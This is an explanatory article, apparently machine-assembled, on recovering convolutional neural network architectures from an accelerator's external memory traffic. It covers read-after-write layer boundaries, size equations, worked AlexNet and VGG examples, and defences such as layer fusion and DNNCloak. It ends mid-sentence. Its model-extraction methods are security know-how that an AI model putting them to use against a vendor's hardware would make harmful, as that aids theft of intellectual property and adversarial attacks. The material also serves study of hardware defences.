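# Recovering convolutional network architectures from memory access patterns

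## How a convolutional network uses external memory

A convolutional neural network (CNN) finds patterns in images and other grid-shaped data by passing small blocks of weights over them. Many devices run CNNs on an accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. It has a small internal buffer and uses a larger external memory. Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) showed that someone who can feed inputs to an accelerator and watch its traffic with the external memory can infer the network's structure, even when the accelerator encrypts its data. This traffic is a side channel, which means it reveals information through how the system runs rather than through its outputs.

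A network's architecture consists of the number and types of its layers, the connections between them and the dimensions of each layer. It does not include the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, so two networks can have the same architecture and entirely different weights.

### Convolution, pooling and fully connected layers

A convolutional layer takes in a feature map, an array of values with a width, a height and a depth. A colour photograph has a depth of three because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The layer also has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, usually square, with the same depth as the input. The accelerator lines up a filter with one corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the value at the same position, and adds the products to get one value of the output feature map. It then moves the filter along and repeats the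 calculation. Multiplying two values and adding the product to a running sum is one multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), the usual unit for counting a layer's work.

*Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) gives a small example. The input is five values wide, five high and two deep. The filter is two wide, two high and two deep, so it contains eight weights. It fits in four positions across and four down, so the output is a single four-by-four grid. Each of the 16 output values takes eight multiply-accumulate operations (MACs), for a total of 128. A second filter with different weights would produce a second grid, so the depth of the output always equals the number of filters.

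Two more settings affect the size of the output. Stride is the number of squares the filter moves at each step. Padding is a border of extra values, normally zeros, around the input, which lets the filter reach past the edge. For an input of width $X$, a filter of width $R$, padding $P$ on each side and stride $S$, the output width is

$$X' = \frac{X - R + 2P}{S} + 1$$

and the same relation holds for the height. In the squared-paper case this gives (5 − 2 + 0)/1 + 1 = 4. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that turns up again and again in this literature, has a first layer with 96 filters of width 11, a stride of 4 and no padding. Its input is 227 values wide, so the output is (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 wide, and 96 deep.

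A pooling layer reduces the width and height of a feature map, but not its depth, by replacing each small window of values with their maximum or average. AlexNet pools the output of its first convolutional layer with 3×3 windows that move two positions at a time, which reduces the width and height from 55 to 27.

In a fully connected layer, every output value is a weighted sum of every input value, so the number of weights is the number of inputs times the number of outputs. These layers usually come last and can be very large. AlexNet's first fully connected layer turns 9,216 values into 4,096 and has about 37.7 million weights, while its first convolutional layer has fewer than 35,000. The convolutional layer still needs more computation, about 105 million MACs, because it uses each weight at 3,025 positions, while the fully connected layer uses each weight once per image. Weerasena and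 Mishra estimate that convolutional layers account for about 90% of a CNN's computation.

Networks also apply an activation function to the values between layers, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava) excludes activation functions from the architecture because these functions change the values of a feature map but not its dimensions.

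### One layer on an accelerator

The accelerators that Weerasena and Mishra describe contain an array of processing elements, each with an arithmetic unit, its own control logic and a little local memory. Neighbouring elements can pass values directly to one another. A shared on-chip memory, called the global buffer, connects the array to ordinary off-chip DRAM. Fetching a value from a neighbour or local memory takes far less energy than fetching it from DRAM, so designers try to reuse each value as often as possible once it is on the chip. Some designs keep a weight in place until every multiplication that uses it is finished, while others keep the running sum in place and move the weights instead.

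Seen from outside, a layer goes through the same steps in either design. The accelerator reads the layer's input feature map and filters from DRAM into the buffer, the processing elements perform the MACs, and the accelerator writes the output feature map back to DRAM. *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) explains that if the data are too large for the buffer, the accelerator works through them in tiles, keeps the partial results on the chip until it has combined them, and writes only the finished feature map to DRAM. The next layer starts by reading that feature map back in.

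Processors often pool a feature map before writing it to external memory, so an observer cannot see how large it was before pooling. Liu and colleagues therefore treat pooling as part of the convolutional layer. On such a chip, AlexNet's first layer writes 27-by-27 feature maps, and the 55-by-55 maps from before pooling stay on the chip. This depends on the processor's design. In tests by Che and Wang, pooling layers produced memory traffic of their own.

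The simplest way to run the network is to devote the whole array to one layer and finish it before starting the next, because each layer's outputs depend on so much of the previous layer. A filter in the second layer extends through the whole depth of the first layer's output, so even one value of the second layer normally depends on every filter of the first. A fully connected layer cannot finish a single output until its entire input exists. Designers can instead use layer fusion, which computes several layers together on the chip so that the results between them never reach external memory. Inferring the architecture from memory traffic works on accelerators that compute the layers separately.

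Accelerators have DRAM because weights and intermediate results do not fit in the limited memory on the chip, according to *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defences by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025). At one byte per weight, AlexNet's first fully connected layer alone takes up about 38 megabytes. Feature maps can be large too. The first convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper classifier from 2014, produces 224 × 224 × 64 values, or about 3.2 million.

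The location of data in memory matters as much as its size. Liu and colleagues use a simple layout from Hua, Zhang and Suh, in which every value occupies one address. The feature maps are stored one after another, starting at address 1, and the weights are stored in a separate area, layer by layer. In the squared-paper example, the 50 input values would fill addresses 1 to 50 and the 16 output values addresses 51 to 66, with the eight weights stored elsewhere. The memory trace, a time-ordered list of reads and writes with their addresses, would then show reads from addresses 1 to 50 and the eight weight addresses, and writes to addresses 51 to 66. The next layer would then read its input from addresses 51 to 66, and these reads from newly written addresses mark the boundary between layers. Real memory transfers blocks of many bytes rather than single values, so a real trace is coarser.

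### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

*SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2021) points out that without encryption, an adversary who taps the memory bus, the wires between the accelerator and the DRAM, can read the entire model directly instead of having to infer it. The standard remedy is an encryption engine on the chip, between the buffer and the bus.

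Such engines commonly use the AES cipher in counter mode. The engine encrypts a block's address together with a version number that changes whenever the accelerator overwrites that address. This produces a pad, a string of random-looking bits, which the engine combines with the data by bitwise exclusive-or (XOR) before sending it to DRAM. When the accelerator reads the block again, the engine regenerates the pad and applies XOR a second time, which restores the data. Each write uses a different pad, so two identical values look unrelated on the bus.

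Estimates of the overhead of memory encryption vary widely. An AES engine handles only 128 bits at a time, and *SeDA* (2025), a design for a secure accelerator, cites an earlier design that needs four engines to cover a single 64-byte block. Che and Wang cite a loss of more than half of overall performance for full encryption. The overhead can be small on a chip designed to hide the contents of memory. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) reports an overhead below 2% for inference, based on a working prototype and simulations, compared with about 30% for general-purpose memory protection. Because an accelerator's memory accesses are predictable, the chip can calculate the version numbers that a general-purpose processor has to store in memory and fetch.

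Data encryption does not hide the addresses. A DRAM chip has no key, so it must receive a location it can act on, together with a read or write command, and both travel on wires that the encryption does not cover. The timing is also visible, because a request appears on the bus when the accelerator makes it. Lee and colleagues accordingly list addresses, request types and timestamps as what an observer can still collect when all the data are encrypted. Many secure designs add integrity checks, but these detect altered data and do not prevent an observer from watching the bus.

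The rate of memory accesses can help distinguish convolutional layers from pooling layers, even without the addresses. In Che and Wang's tests, convolutional layers averaged 95.25 accesses per millisecond and pooling layers averaged 31.52.

The predictability that keeps the overhead of encryption low can also help an observer recover the architecture. *GuardNN* notes that as long as the accelerator does not skip zeros while it runs, a given network's access pattern and timing do not depend on the input or the weights. This is good for users' privacy, because photographs of two different people produce the same trace. But it also means that on a given accelerator the trace reflects only the architecture and how the chip schedules it, and an observer can repeat the measurement at will without variation from the data. On chips that do skip zeros, the pattern depends on the data, and Hua, Zhang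 and Suh found that the writes then leak information about the weights as well, though recovering weights is a different attack from recovering the architecture.

### The assumed attacker

Liu and colleagues describe the situation that Hua, Zhang and Suh had in mind. The owner of a model wants customers to run it on their own hardware without learning its structure. The attacker is a customer whom cryptographers would call "honest-but-curious", meaning that she wants to know the details of the model but does not interfere with its normal execution. She cannot observe or disturb what happens inside the chip. She can choose the inputs, see the outputs, and record the address and time of every external memory access and whether it was a read or a write.

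The attacker does not have the weights or any of the values that pass between layers. Knowing the input and output still helps her, because they give her the dimensions of the first feature map and the length of the last, and the layers in between must get from those dimensions to that length.

How reasonable this assumption is depends on the device. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, observe that attackers can often get physical access to smart cameras, drones and sensors. One device may be enough, since every copy of a product runs the same model. However, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepSniffer*, object that the bus of a general-purpose processor or a graphics processor (GPU) does not expose the traffic for all feature maps and weights, because a complex memory hierarchy lies in between. Lee and colleagues note that bus snooping does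 not apply when the memory sits in the same package as the processor, which is why some security models trust such memory as if it were on the chip. Experiments are needed to show whether anyone can record a usable trace from commercial hardware.

### Why architectures are worth protecting

The usual argument for keeping a model secret is that it is expensive intellectual property. Developing one can take a proprietary data set, a great deal of computing power and custom training methods, and Lee and colleagues count both architectures and weights among a developer's assets. The argument is stronger for the weights. Someone who recovers only the architecture avoids the search for a design that works, but she still has to train the network on her own data and may end up with a less accurate one. If a company uses AlexNet or VGG-16 unchanged, an attacker gains little by recovering the architecture,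 since anyone can look it up.

A recovered architecture also helps an attacker make adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. An attacker without access to the weights can train a substitute network, craft adversarial images against it and try them on the target. This tends to work better when the substitute resembles the target. Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, inferred internal details of a network from only its answers to queries, and found that those details made adversarial images more effective. Hu and colleagues measured the effect with architectures they had extracted from a GPU. Their attacks succeeded 75.9% of the time with the extracted architecture, and between 14.6% and 25.5% without it.

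That is a large difference, but it comes from one team's test of its own method, and an attacker who guessed the right public architecture would get the same benefit. Side channels are attractive partly because they save effort. Hu and colleagues cite a figure of 40 GPU-days to find a simple seven-layer architecture by queries alone, even with the number and types of layers known in advance.

Weerasena and Mishra also raise a privacy concern, because the architecture hints at what a user of a shared accelerator is doing and can assist attacks that try to reconstruct training data. *GuardNN*, by contrast, encrypts inputs, outputs and weights but explicitly treats the network's structure as public information. Three of its four authors, Hua, Zhang and Suh, had shown two years earlier how to recover a network's structure.

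## How read-after-write dependencies reveal the layers

While an accelerator computes a convolutional layer, it reads only the layer's weights and the feature map that the previous layer produced, both of which were in memory before the layer began. It writes the finished output values but does not read them back until the next layer, because no output value depends on another from the same layer. A read from an address that the accelerator wrote earlier, called a read-after-write dependency, therefore marks the start of a new layer. Liu and colleagues use the first such read to find each layer boundary, which they place at the clock cycle of the new layer's first memory access.

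After the first boundary, the observer has to be a little more careful. Throughout the second layer, the accelerator reads addresses that the first layer wrote, and only the earliest of these reads marks a boundary. So she starts a fresh list of written addresses at each boundary and waits for the first read from that list. If layer $i$ starts at time $c_i$, and $W_i(t)$ is the set of addresses that the accelerator has written between $c_i$ and $t$, the next layer starts at

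$$c_{i+1} = \min\{\,t > c_i : \text{the accelerator reads an address in } W_i(t)\,\}$$

An attacker can also use the record of reads and writes to tell what each address holds, as Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. Addresses that the accelerator reads but never writes hold weights, while those it writes hold feature maps. A feature map is the output of the layer that writes it and the input of any layer that reads it later.

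The accelerator reads the network's input photograph without having written it, so this rule would misclassify the photograph as weights. The attacker chose the photograph and knows its size, so she can subtract that size from the total.

### A two-layer example

In a small example network, the input is six values wide, six high and one deep, and is stored at addresses 1 to 36. The first layer has two 3×3×1 filters, or 18 weights, and produces a 4×4×2 feature map at addresses 37 to 68. The second layer has four 3×3×2 filters, or 72 weights, and produces a 2×2×4 feature map at addresses 69 to 84. Both layers have a stride of 1 and no padding. The weights are in a separate area that starts at address 1001. If the buffer can hold all the data for one layer, the accelerator reads each value once per layer, and the memory trace has 206 accesses.

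| Accesses | Type | Addresses | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 36th | Read | 1–36 | Network input |
| 37th to 54th | Read | 1001–1018 | First layer's weights |
| 55th to 86th | Write | 37–68 | First layer's output |
| **87th** to 118th | Read | **37**–68 | Second layer's input |
| 119th to 190th | Read | 1019–1090 | Second layer's weights |
| 191st to 206th | Write | 69–84 | Second layer's output |

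The observer sees the first three columns and must work out the fourth. The first 54 accesses are reads from addresses that the accelerator has not written. She knows the input has 36 values, so the other 18 addresses must hold weights. The accelerator then writes to addresses 37 to 68, and at the 87th access it reads address 37. This first read-after-write dependency marks the boundary between the two layers. The first layer therefore has 36 input values, 18 weights and 68 − 37 + 1 = 32 output values.

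After the boundary, the accelerator reads the 32 values it has just written and 72 addresses it has never written, so the second layer has 32 inputs and 72 weights. It writes 16 values and the trace ends. Nothing reads address 69 afterwards, but the observer knows the network returns 16 values, which confirms that this is the last layer.

She now has three sizes for each layer. She does not yet know that the 32 values form a 4×4×2 block rather than, say, a 2×2×8 one. To find out, she has to solve for the layer parameters.

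*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), which proposes a defence, points out that the distance between a write and the read of the same address also indicates the size of a layer. In the paper's example, the accelerator writes address 37 at the 55th access and reads it 32 accesses later. The distance is the same for every address up to 68 and equals the size of the feature map.

The first read of address 37 marks the boundary between the layers correctly because the second layer reads its input before its weights. If the accelerator fetched the 72 weights first, the read-after-write distance would grow to 104 accesses, and the first read of address 37 would come at the 159th access. An observer who relied on that read alone would assign all 90 weights to the first layer and none to the second, but would still get the sizes of the feature maps right.

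### From addresses to sizes

In general, let $z^{in}_i$, $z^{f}_i$ and $z^{out}_i$ be the numbers of input values, weights and output values in layer $i$. Liu and colleagues express the observer's count between two boundaries as

$$r_i = z^{in}_i + z^{f}_i, \qquad w_i = z^{out}_i$$

where $r_i$ is the number of addresses read and $w_i$ the number of addresses written. These are footprints, so each address counts once however often the accelerator returns to it. In a simple chain of layers, $z^{in}_i$ is the size of the previous layer's output, and subtracting it from $r_i$ leaves the number of weights.

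An observer with a complete trace can find an array's size by counting the distinct addresses accessed. Contiguous storage helps when the trace is incomplete, because the lowest and highest addresses give the size even if the observer misses some accesses in between. Contiguous storage also makes it easy to see where one array stops and another starts.

Scrambling the addresses with a fixed rule leaves the dependency visible. If the rule moves the data at address 37 to address 5,912, the accelerator writes to 5,912 and later reads from it. The observer can no longer work out an array's size from its range of addresses, but can still do so by counting them. Liu and colleagues therefore note that randomising the memory layout once, at compile time, does not stop the attack by itself. An effective defence has to break the link between a write and the later read of the same data.

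Real memory transfers introduce some rounding. If each value takes one byte and memory moves 64 bytes at a time, the example's 36-value input fits in a single block, and the method is useless at that scale. The first feature map of VGG-16, with 3,211,264 values, fills exactly 50,176 blocks, so an error of one block hardly matters. The observer also has to know how many bytes each value takes, and can work this out from the known input. If 36 values occupy 144 bytes, each value takes four bytes, at least in that layer.

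### Bypasses and branches

Many networks have bypass connections, which carry a feature map past one or more layers and combine it with a later one, usually by addition. Suppose the example had a third layer that read addresses 69 to 84 and wrote a feature map of the same size to addresses 85 to 100. If the accelerator then read both ranges and wrote 16 values to addresses 101 to 116, the observer would see a step with two input maps, one of them from two layers back. The step uses no weights and writes half as many values as it reads, which fits an addition, whereas joining the two maps end to end would give 32 values.

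Hua, Zhang and Suh used this kind of dependency in their analysis of SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with bypasses and branches. They assumed that the accelerator adds the two feature maps in a separate step, after both are in memory.

The boundary rule can miss a layer at a branch, where two or more layers read the same output. Suppose two layers read addresses 69–84. One applies four 1×1×4 filters, or 16 weights, and writes to addresses 85–100. The other applies four 3×3×4 filters with padding, or 144 weights, and writes to addresses 101–116. The first read of address 69 marks the start of the first branch. When the second branch starts, the accelerator reads address 69 again, but it wrote that address before the last boundary, so the rule does not register a new layer. The observer would record one layer with 16 inputs, 160 weights and 32 outputs.

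A second pass over the same input with different weights suggests a branch but does not prove one, because an accelerator also makes several passes when a layer has too many filters for the buffer. If the filters in both passes have the same dimensions, stride and padding, the two passes are equivalent to a single layer, so the distinction does not affect the computation. In this example the filters differ. The first pass uses 16 weights to produce 16 values, and the second uses 144. A single convolutional layer would keep the same ratio of weights to output values throughout.

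*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang et al., 2019), an earlier paper from the team behind *DeepSniffer*, gives a general procedure for reconstructing these connections once the layers are known. The procedure connects each layer to every later layer that reads addresses the earlier layer wrote. If a layer other than the last has no visible reader, the procedure connects it to the next layer in the sequence.

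They need the second step because they worked on a GPU, whose cache can supply a recently written feature map without a read from external memory. Bypasses and branches still tend to be visible, because the GPU finishes one branch before it starts another, and by the time it reads the older feature map again, the cache has often discarded it. In their measurements, more than 98% of the reads by addition layers missed the cache and went to memory.

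### When the inference fails

The rule depends on the accelerator writing each layer's output to memory and reading it back. On an accelerator that processes one layer at a time, the amount of data can be very large. According to *Fused-Layer CNN Accelerators* (Alwani, Chen and colleagues, 2016), the first convolutional layer of VGGNet-E, a deeper relative of VGG-16, reads 0.6 megabytes of input and 7 kilobytes of weights, then writes 12.3 megabytes of feature maps, which the second layer immediately reads back.

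Alwani and colleagues proposed layer fusion to eliminate this traffic and save memory bandwidth. With two 3×3 layers and a stride of 1, each position in the final output depends on a 3×3 patch of the middle feature map, which in turn depends on a 5×5 patch of the input. The accelerator loads the 5×5 patch, computes the middle values, uses them and discards them. It then moves one position and loads only the new column of input. In their prototype, fusing the first five convolutional layers of VGGNet-E reduced feature map transfers from 77 megabytes to 3.6 megabytes per image and required 362 kilobytes of extra on-chip storage.

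If an accelerator fused the two layers in the example, it would never write the 32 middle values to memory or read them back. The observer would see 36 inputs, 90 weights and 16 outputs, with no boundary between the layers. She might notice a problem, because no single layer with square filters fits those three numbers. But the trace would not contain the size of the missing feature map.

Fusion may cover only part of the network. Alwani and colleagues focused on the early layers, where feature maps make up most of the data. After the eighth layer of VGGNet-E, weights make up most of the data, so there is less to gain from fusion. An accelerator that fused only the early layers would still expose the boundaries between later ones.

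Compilers can also combine, or fuse, a network's operations. *Layer Sequence Extraction of Optimized DNNs Using Side-Channel Information Leaks* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier recovery methods based on machine learning fail on fused networks. It proposes a new method for them, so fusion may make recovery harder but not impossible.

An accelerator can also hide a layer boundary without fusion by keeping a small output on the chip until the next layer reads it. Lee, Kang and colleagues report in *Analysis of the Effect of Off-chip Memory Access on the Performance* that large on-chip memories are common in neural processors. The outputs of late layers are the most likely to stay there. For example, AlexNet's first fully connected layer produces only 4,096 values, or four kilobytes at one byte each, although its weights still have to come from DRAM.

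If the chip keeps only part of a layer's output in its buffer, the trace still shows the layer boundary, but the output looks too small. With half of the first layer's output in the buffer, the example trace would show 16 values written and read instead of 32. Che and Wang's *DNNCloak* does this on purpose, keeping a randomly chosen portion of each feature map on the chip.

Reused buffers cause a different problem. To save memory, an accelerator might write the second layer's output to addresses 1 to 16, which previously held the network's input, so address 1 would hold unrelated values at different times. An observer who gave each address a permanent label would mislabel the reused addresses, and one who counted every earlier write would find false dependencies when the device processed a second image. Restarting the list at each boundary avoids most of these errors, because a read depends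 only on the most recent write to its address.

Tiling, in which the accelerator processes a layer in pieces, is harmless as long as partial results stay on the chip. The accelerator may read some inputs more than once, but the footprint does not change. If the partial results don't fit on the chip, the accelerator writes them to DRAM and reads them back before the layer is finished, which produces a false boundary.

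Suppose the second layer in the example first processes only half the depth of its input. It writes 16 partial sums to addresses 69–84, reads them back, adds the contribution from the other half and writes the totals to the same addresses. The rule would place a boundary at the first read of address 69, in the middle of the layer. The second round of writes suggests that this boundary may be false, because a finished feature map is normally written only once. Che and Wang's defence deliberately splits layers to create extra boundaries like this.

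Pooling the output before it leaves the chip changes what the observer can measure but does not affect the boundary. If the first layer in the example pooled its output with non-overlapping 2×2 windows, the accelerator would write eight values instead of 32. The observer would know the size after pooling and would have to consider different combinations of filter and pooling window that could produce it. Pooling at that point reduces the data to transfer and, as Alwani and colleagues note, adds almost no overhead, so designers have good reason to do it.

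Weerasena and Mishra can detect merged pooling by comparing the number of values written to the on-chip buffer with the number written to DRAM. This requires observing traffic inside the chip, which Hua, Zhang and Suh's attacker cannot do.

Finally, an accelerator could start a layer before it has finished the previous one. The top row of the second layer's output depends on only the top three rows of the first layer's output, so the first read of address 37 could come while the accelerator was still writing the first layer's bottom row. A count of the addresses written by then would be too low. The observer could correct the count by including later writes to the same contiguous range, if the layout was not scrambled.

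### Other signs of a boundary

Weight addresses also help locate the boundaries between layers. Che and Wang observe that these addresses shift noticeably at each boundary, because each layer needs its own filters and a device stores them together. This would help in several of the cases above. If the second layer fetched its weights before its input, the move from addresses 1001–1018 to 1019–1090 would show that a new layer had started before the first read of address 37. The shift can also remain visible when an output stays on the chip. It is less reliable when an accelerator loads the weights of several layers in advance, and scrambling the addresses hides it.

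Changes in the rate of memory accesses can separate layers of different types, such as the convolutional and pooling layers that Che and Wang measured. Fully connected layers should also stand out, because they use each weight only once per image and so need far more data for the same amount of arithmetic. The rate is less useful for separating two similar convolutional layers, because it may hardly change between them.

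Some accelerators also have to reconfigure themselves between layers. Weerasena and Mishra describe designs that switch the links between neighbouring processing elements on or off at the start of each layer, and most accelerators send such settings over a separate, low-bandwidth bus. Bursts of activity on that bus mark the layer boundaries even if the feature maps never leave the chip, but an attacker would also need access to the accelerator's internal wiring to see them.

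## How data sizes narrow the possible architectures

The observer in the two-layer example knew that the first layer had 36 inputs, 18 weights and 32 outputs, but not whether the outputs formed a 4×4×2 block or a 2×2×8 one. She can work this out from the number of weights. A 2×2×8 output needs eight filters, and 18 weights do not divide evenly among eight. The only other possible block, 1×1×32, would need 32 filters and fails for the same reason. The output must therefore be 4×4×2, which needs two filters with nine weights each, so the filters must be 3×3×1.

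For larger layers, several combinations of settings can produce the same three sizes. Liu and colleagues treat the search as an integer feasibility problem, which means finding every set of whole numbers that satisfies a list of equations and inequalities.

### The constraints

Liu and colleagues assume that feature maps and filters are square. If a layer's input has width $W_{in}$ and depth $D_{in}$, its output has width $W_{out}$ and depth $D_{out}$, and its filters have width $F$, then the three sizes are

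$$z^{in} = W_{in}^2 D_{in}, \qquad z^{out} = W_{out}^2 D_{out}, \qquad z^{f} = F^2 D_{in} D_{out}$$

The formula for $z^f$ counts $D_{out}$ filters, each with $F^2 D_{in}$ weights. It does not apply to networks whose filters cover only part of the input's depth. The observer already knows $W_{in}$ and $D_{in}$, because the input is either the photograph she chose or the output of a layer whose dimensions she has worked out. She needs to find $F$, $W_{out}$ and $D_{out}$.

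The widths also depend on stride, padding and pooling. If the accelerator pools the output before writing it to memory, the width changes in two steps:

$$W_{conv} = \frac{W_{in} - F + P}{S} + 1, \qquad W_{out} = \frac{W_{conv} - F_p + P_p}{S_p} + 1$$

$W_{conv}$ is the width before pooling, which the observer cannot see. $S$ is the stride of the filter and $P$ is the total padding across both sides. $F_p$, $S_p$ and $P_p$ are the width, stride and total padding of the pooling window. Without pooling, $W_{out}$ equals $W_{conv}$.

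Many absurd designs satisfy these equations, so Liu and colleagues add some limits:

$$S \le F \le \frac{W_{in}}{2}, \qquad S_p \le F_p \le W_{conv}, \qquad P < F, \qquad P_p < F_p$$

A stride larger than the filter would skip part of the input, and padding as wide as the filter could leave the filter covering only zeros. The limits on padding mean that a layer's output cannot be wider than its input.

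These limits describe sensible designs, but real networks sometimes break them. ResNet, a family of image classifiers with bypass connections, uses 1×1 filters with a stride of 2 in some of its bypasses. An observer who required the stride to be no larger than the filter width ($S \le F$) would rule out the real design of those layers and might conclude that they use a stride of 1 followed by pooling.

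Fully connected layers are much easier to recover. Weerasena and Mishra recognise one by checking whether the number of weights equals the number of inputs times the number of outputs. If it does, the layer has no other dimensions to work out.

### Padding and rounding

Liu and colleagues use the total padding in the width equation, while Weerasena and Mishra count the padding on each side and write $2P$. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022), which studies chips that do their arithmetic inside memory arrays, also uses $2P$. The choice can change the list of candidate architectures, because $2P$ is always even and so excludes any with an odd total.

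For example, VGG-16's second convolutional layer has a 224×224×64 input and 36,864 weights, and the accelerator writes 802,816 values if it pools on the chip. The real layer has 64 filters of width 3 and a 112×112×64 output after pooling. A layer with 16 filters of width 6, no pooling and a 224×224×16 output would have the same sizes, but it would need a total padding of 5. Liu and colleagues' equations allow this, with three zeros on one side and two on the other. An observer who assumes equal padding on both sides would reject this alternative, because its output would be 223 or 225 wide.

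Rounding also affects which architectures the sizes rule out. When Weerasena and Mishra test different amounts of padding for AlexNet's first layer, they reject a padding of 1 on each side because it gives an output width of 55.5. Neural-network software usually rounds such results down and ignores the strip at the edge where the filter no longer fits. With rounding, paddings of 0 and 1 both give a width of 55, so the observer can't use the sizes to tell them apart.

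An observer who accepts only exact division may rule out the correct architecture. ResNet's first layer applies 7×7 filters with a stride of 2 and a padding of 3 on each side to a 224-wide image. The formula for output width gives 112.5, but the actual output is 112 wide. Allowing for rounding keeps designs like this one on the list of candidates but makes the list longer.

### The ratio of filter width to output width

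The observer can find the proportions of a layer before she considers stride, padding or pooling. Dividing the number of weights by the number of outputs cancels the unknown depth $D_{out}$:

$$\frac{z^f}{z^{out}} = \frac{F^2 D_{in}}{W_{out}^2}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{F}{W_{out}} = \sqrt{\frac{z^f}{z^{out} D_{in}}}$$

The attacker knows everything on the right-hand side, so she can compute the ratio $F/W_{out}$. If it is $a/b$ in lowest terms, then $F = ak$ and $W_{out} = bk$ for some whole number $k$, and the depth is $D_{out} = z^{out}/(b^2k^2)$. The three unknowns $F$, $W_{out}$ and $D_{out}$ now depend only on $k$.

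The possible values of $k$ are limited because the depth must be a whole number, the filter can be at most half as wide as the input, and the output cannot be wider than the input. VGG-16's first layer has a ratio of 3/224 and an input 224 wide, so $k$ can only be 1. The observer then knows that the layer has 3×3 filters and a 224×224×64 output. The value of $k$ is more likely to be uncertain when a layer shrinks its feature map, because a wider output might also fit.

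Learning the filter width from another source removes the uncertainty about $k$. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) applies the same size relations to compiled programs on ordinary processors, where an analyst can examine the instructions as well as the memory addresses. Given the filter width, the method divides the number of weights by $D_{in}F^2$ to get the output depth, then takes the square root of $z^{out}/D_{out}$ to get the output width.

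The hardware can also limit the filter size. On the in-memory chips, each weight in a filter takes up one row of an array, and the first layer's filters fit in fewer than 128 rows. A colour image has a depth of 3, so a first-layer filter of width $F$ has $3F^2$ weights. This must be less than 128, so the filter can be at most six wide. The limit applies only to that design. AlexNet's first filters have 363 weights each and would not fit.

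### AlexNet's second layer

AlexNet's second convolutional layer has a 27×27×96 input, 614,400 weights and, after pooling, 43,264 output values. Dividing the number of weights by the input depth gives $F^2 D_{out} = 6{,}400$, where $F$ is the filter width and $D_{out}$ is the number of filters. Weerasena and Mishra list nine pairs of values that satisfy this equation, and $F = 1$ gives a tenth pair. Each pair implies an output width of $\sqrt{43{,}264/D_{out}}$ after pooling.

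| Filter width | Number of filters | Implied output width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 10.4 |
| **5** | **256** | **13** |
| 8 | 100 | 20.8 |
| **10** | **64** | **26** |
| 16 | 25 | 41.6 |
| 20 | 16 | 52 |
| 40 | 4 | 104 |
| 80 | 1 | 208 |

Only five of the ten pairs give a whole-number width. The ratio formula leads directly to the same five:

$$\frac{F}{W_{out}} = \sqrt{\frac{614{,}400}{43{,}264 \times 96}} = \sqrt{\frac{25}{169}} = \frac{5}{13}$$

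The filter width is $F = 5k$, the output width is $W_{out} = 13k$ and the output depth is $D_{out} = 256/k^2$, where $k$ can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Because the input is 27 wide, the filter can be at most 13 wide and the output at most 27, which leaves only $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. The layer has either 256 filters of width 5 and a 13×13×256 output, which is the real design, or 64 filters of width 10 and a 26×26×64 output.

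The observer also needs values for stride, padding and pooling that produce each output width from the 27-wide input. For the 10×10 filters, a stride of 1 and a total padding of 8 give a width of (27 − 10 + 8)/1 + 1 = 26 without pooling. Several combinations work for the 5×5 filters.

| Filter width | Stride | Total padding | Width before pooling | Pooling | Final width | MACs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
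| 5 (real design) | 1 | 4 | 27 | 3×3, stride 2 | 13 | 448 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 26 | 2×2, stride 2 | 13 | 415 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 23 | 11×11, stride 1 | 13 | 325 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 13 | None | 13 | 104 |
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 26 | None | 26 | 415 |

The table does not include every combination. Stride, padding and pooling are less certain than depth and filter width because they affect only the width equations. The number of weights depends on depth and filter width, so the observer can check those against two exact counts. Up to six settings together determine the remaining change in width, and a change in one can offset a change in another.

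Weerasena and Mishra narrow the pooling settings with assumptions about typical networks. They expect a stride greater than 1, no padding and a small window, and their search starts with the smallest windows and accepts the first combination that fits. These assumptions would rule out the 11×11 window in the table, but they would give the wrong answer for a network with unusual pooling. If an accelerator handles pooling as a separate layer with its own memory traffic, the observer can directly measure the width before pooling.

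### Why the next layer fits both options

The sizes of the third layer, which has 884,736 weights and 64,896 outputs, do not rule out the 10×10 option, because both possible inputs can produce a 13×13×384 output. If the input is 13×13×256, the ratio of filter width to output width is 3/13, and the layer can have 384 filters of width 3 with a stride of 1 and a total padding of 2. If the input is 26×26×64, the ratio is 6/13, and the layer can have 384 filters of width 6 with a stride of 2 and a total padding of 4.

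This is not a coincidence. If a feature map is $k$ times as wide and has $1/k^2$ of the depth, its size stays the same. The next layer can keep the same number of weights if its filters are also $k$ times as wide:

$$(kF)^2 \times \frac{D_{in}}{k^2} \times D_{out} = F^2 D_{in} D_{out}$$

Multiplying the stride and padding by $k$ as well leaves the output width unchanged and satisfies all of Liu and colleagues' limits. Checking the next convolutional layer therefore never eliminates an alternative that is wider and shallower than the real feature map.

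Narrower and deeper alternatives are easier to reject. Suppose a layer produces a 26×26×64 feature map and the next layer uses 3×3 filters. An observer who guessed 13×13×256 instead could discard that option because the next layer would need 1.5×1.5 filters.

### Using execution time as a filter

The attack has one more way to shorten the list. As Mohammadi and colleagues describe it, the attacker measures how long each layer takes and discards candidates whose number of MACs does not match the time. Each value before pooling takes $F^2 D_{in}$ MACs, and the layer computes $W_{conv}^2 D_{out}$ such values, so

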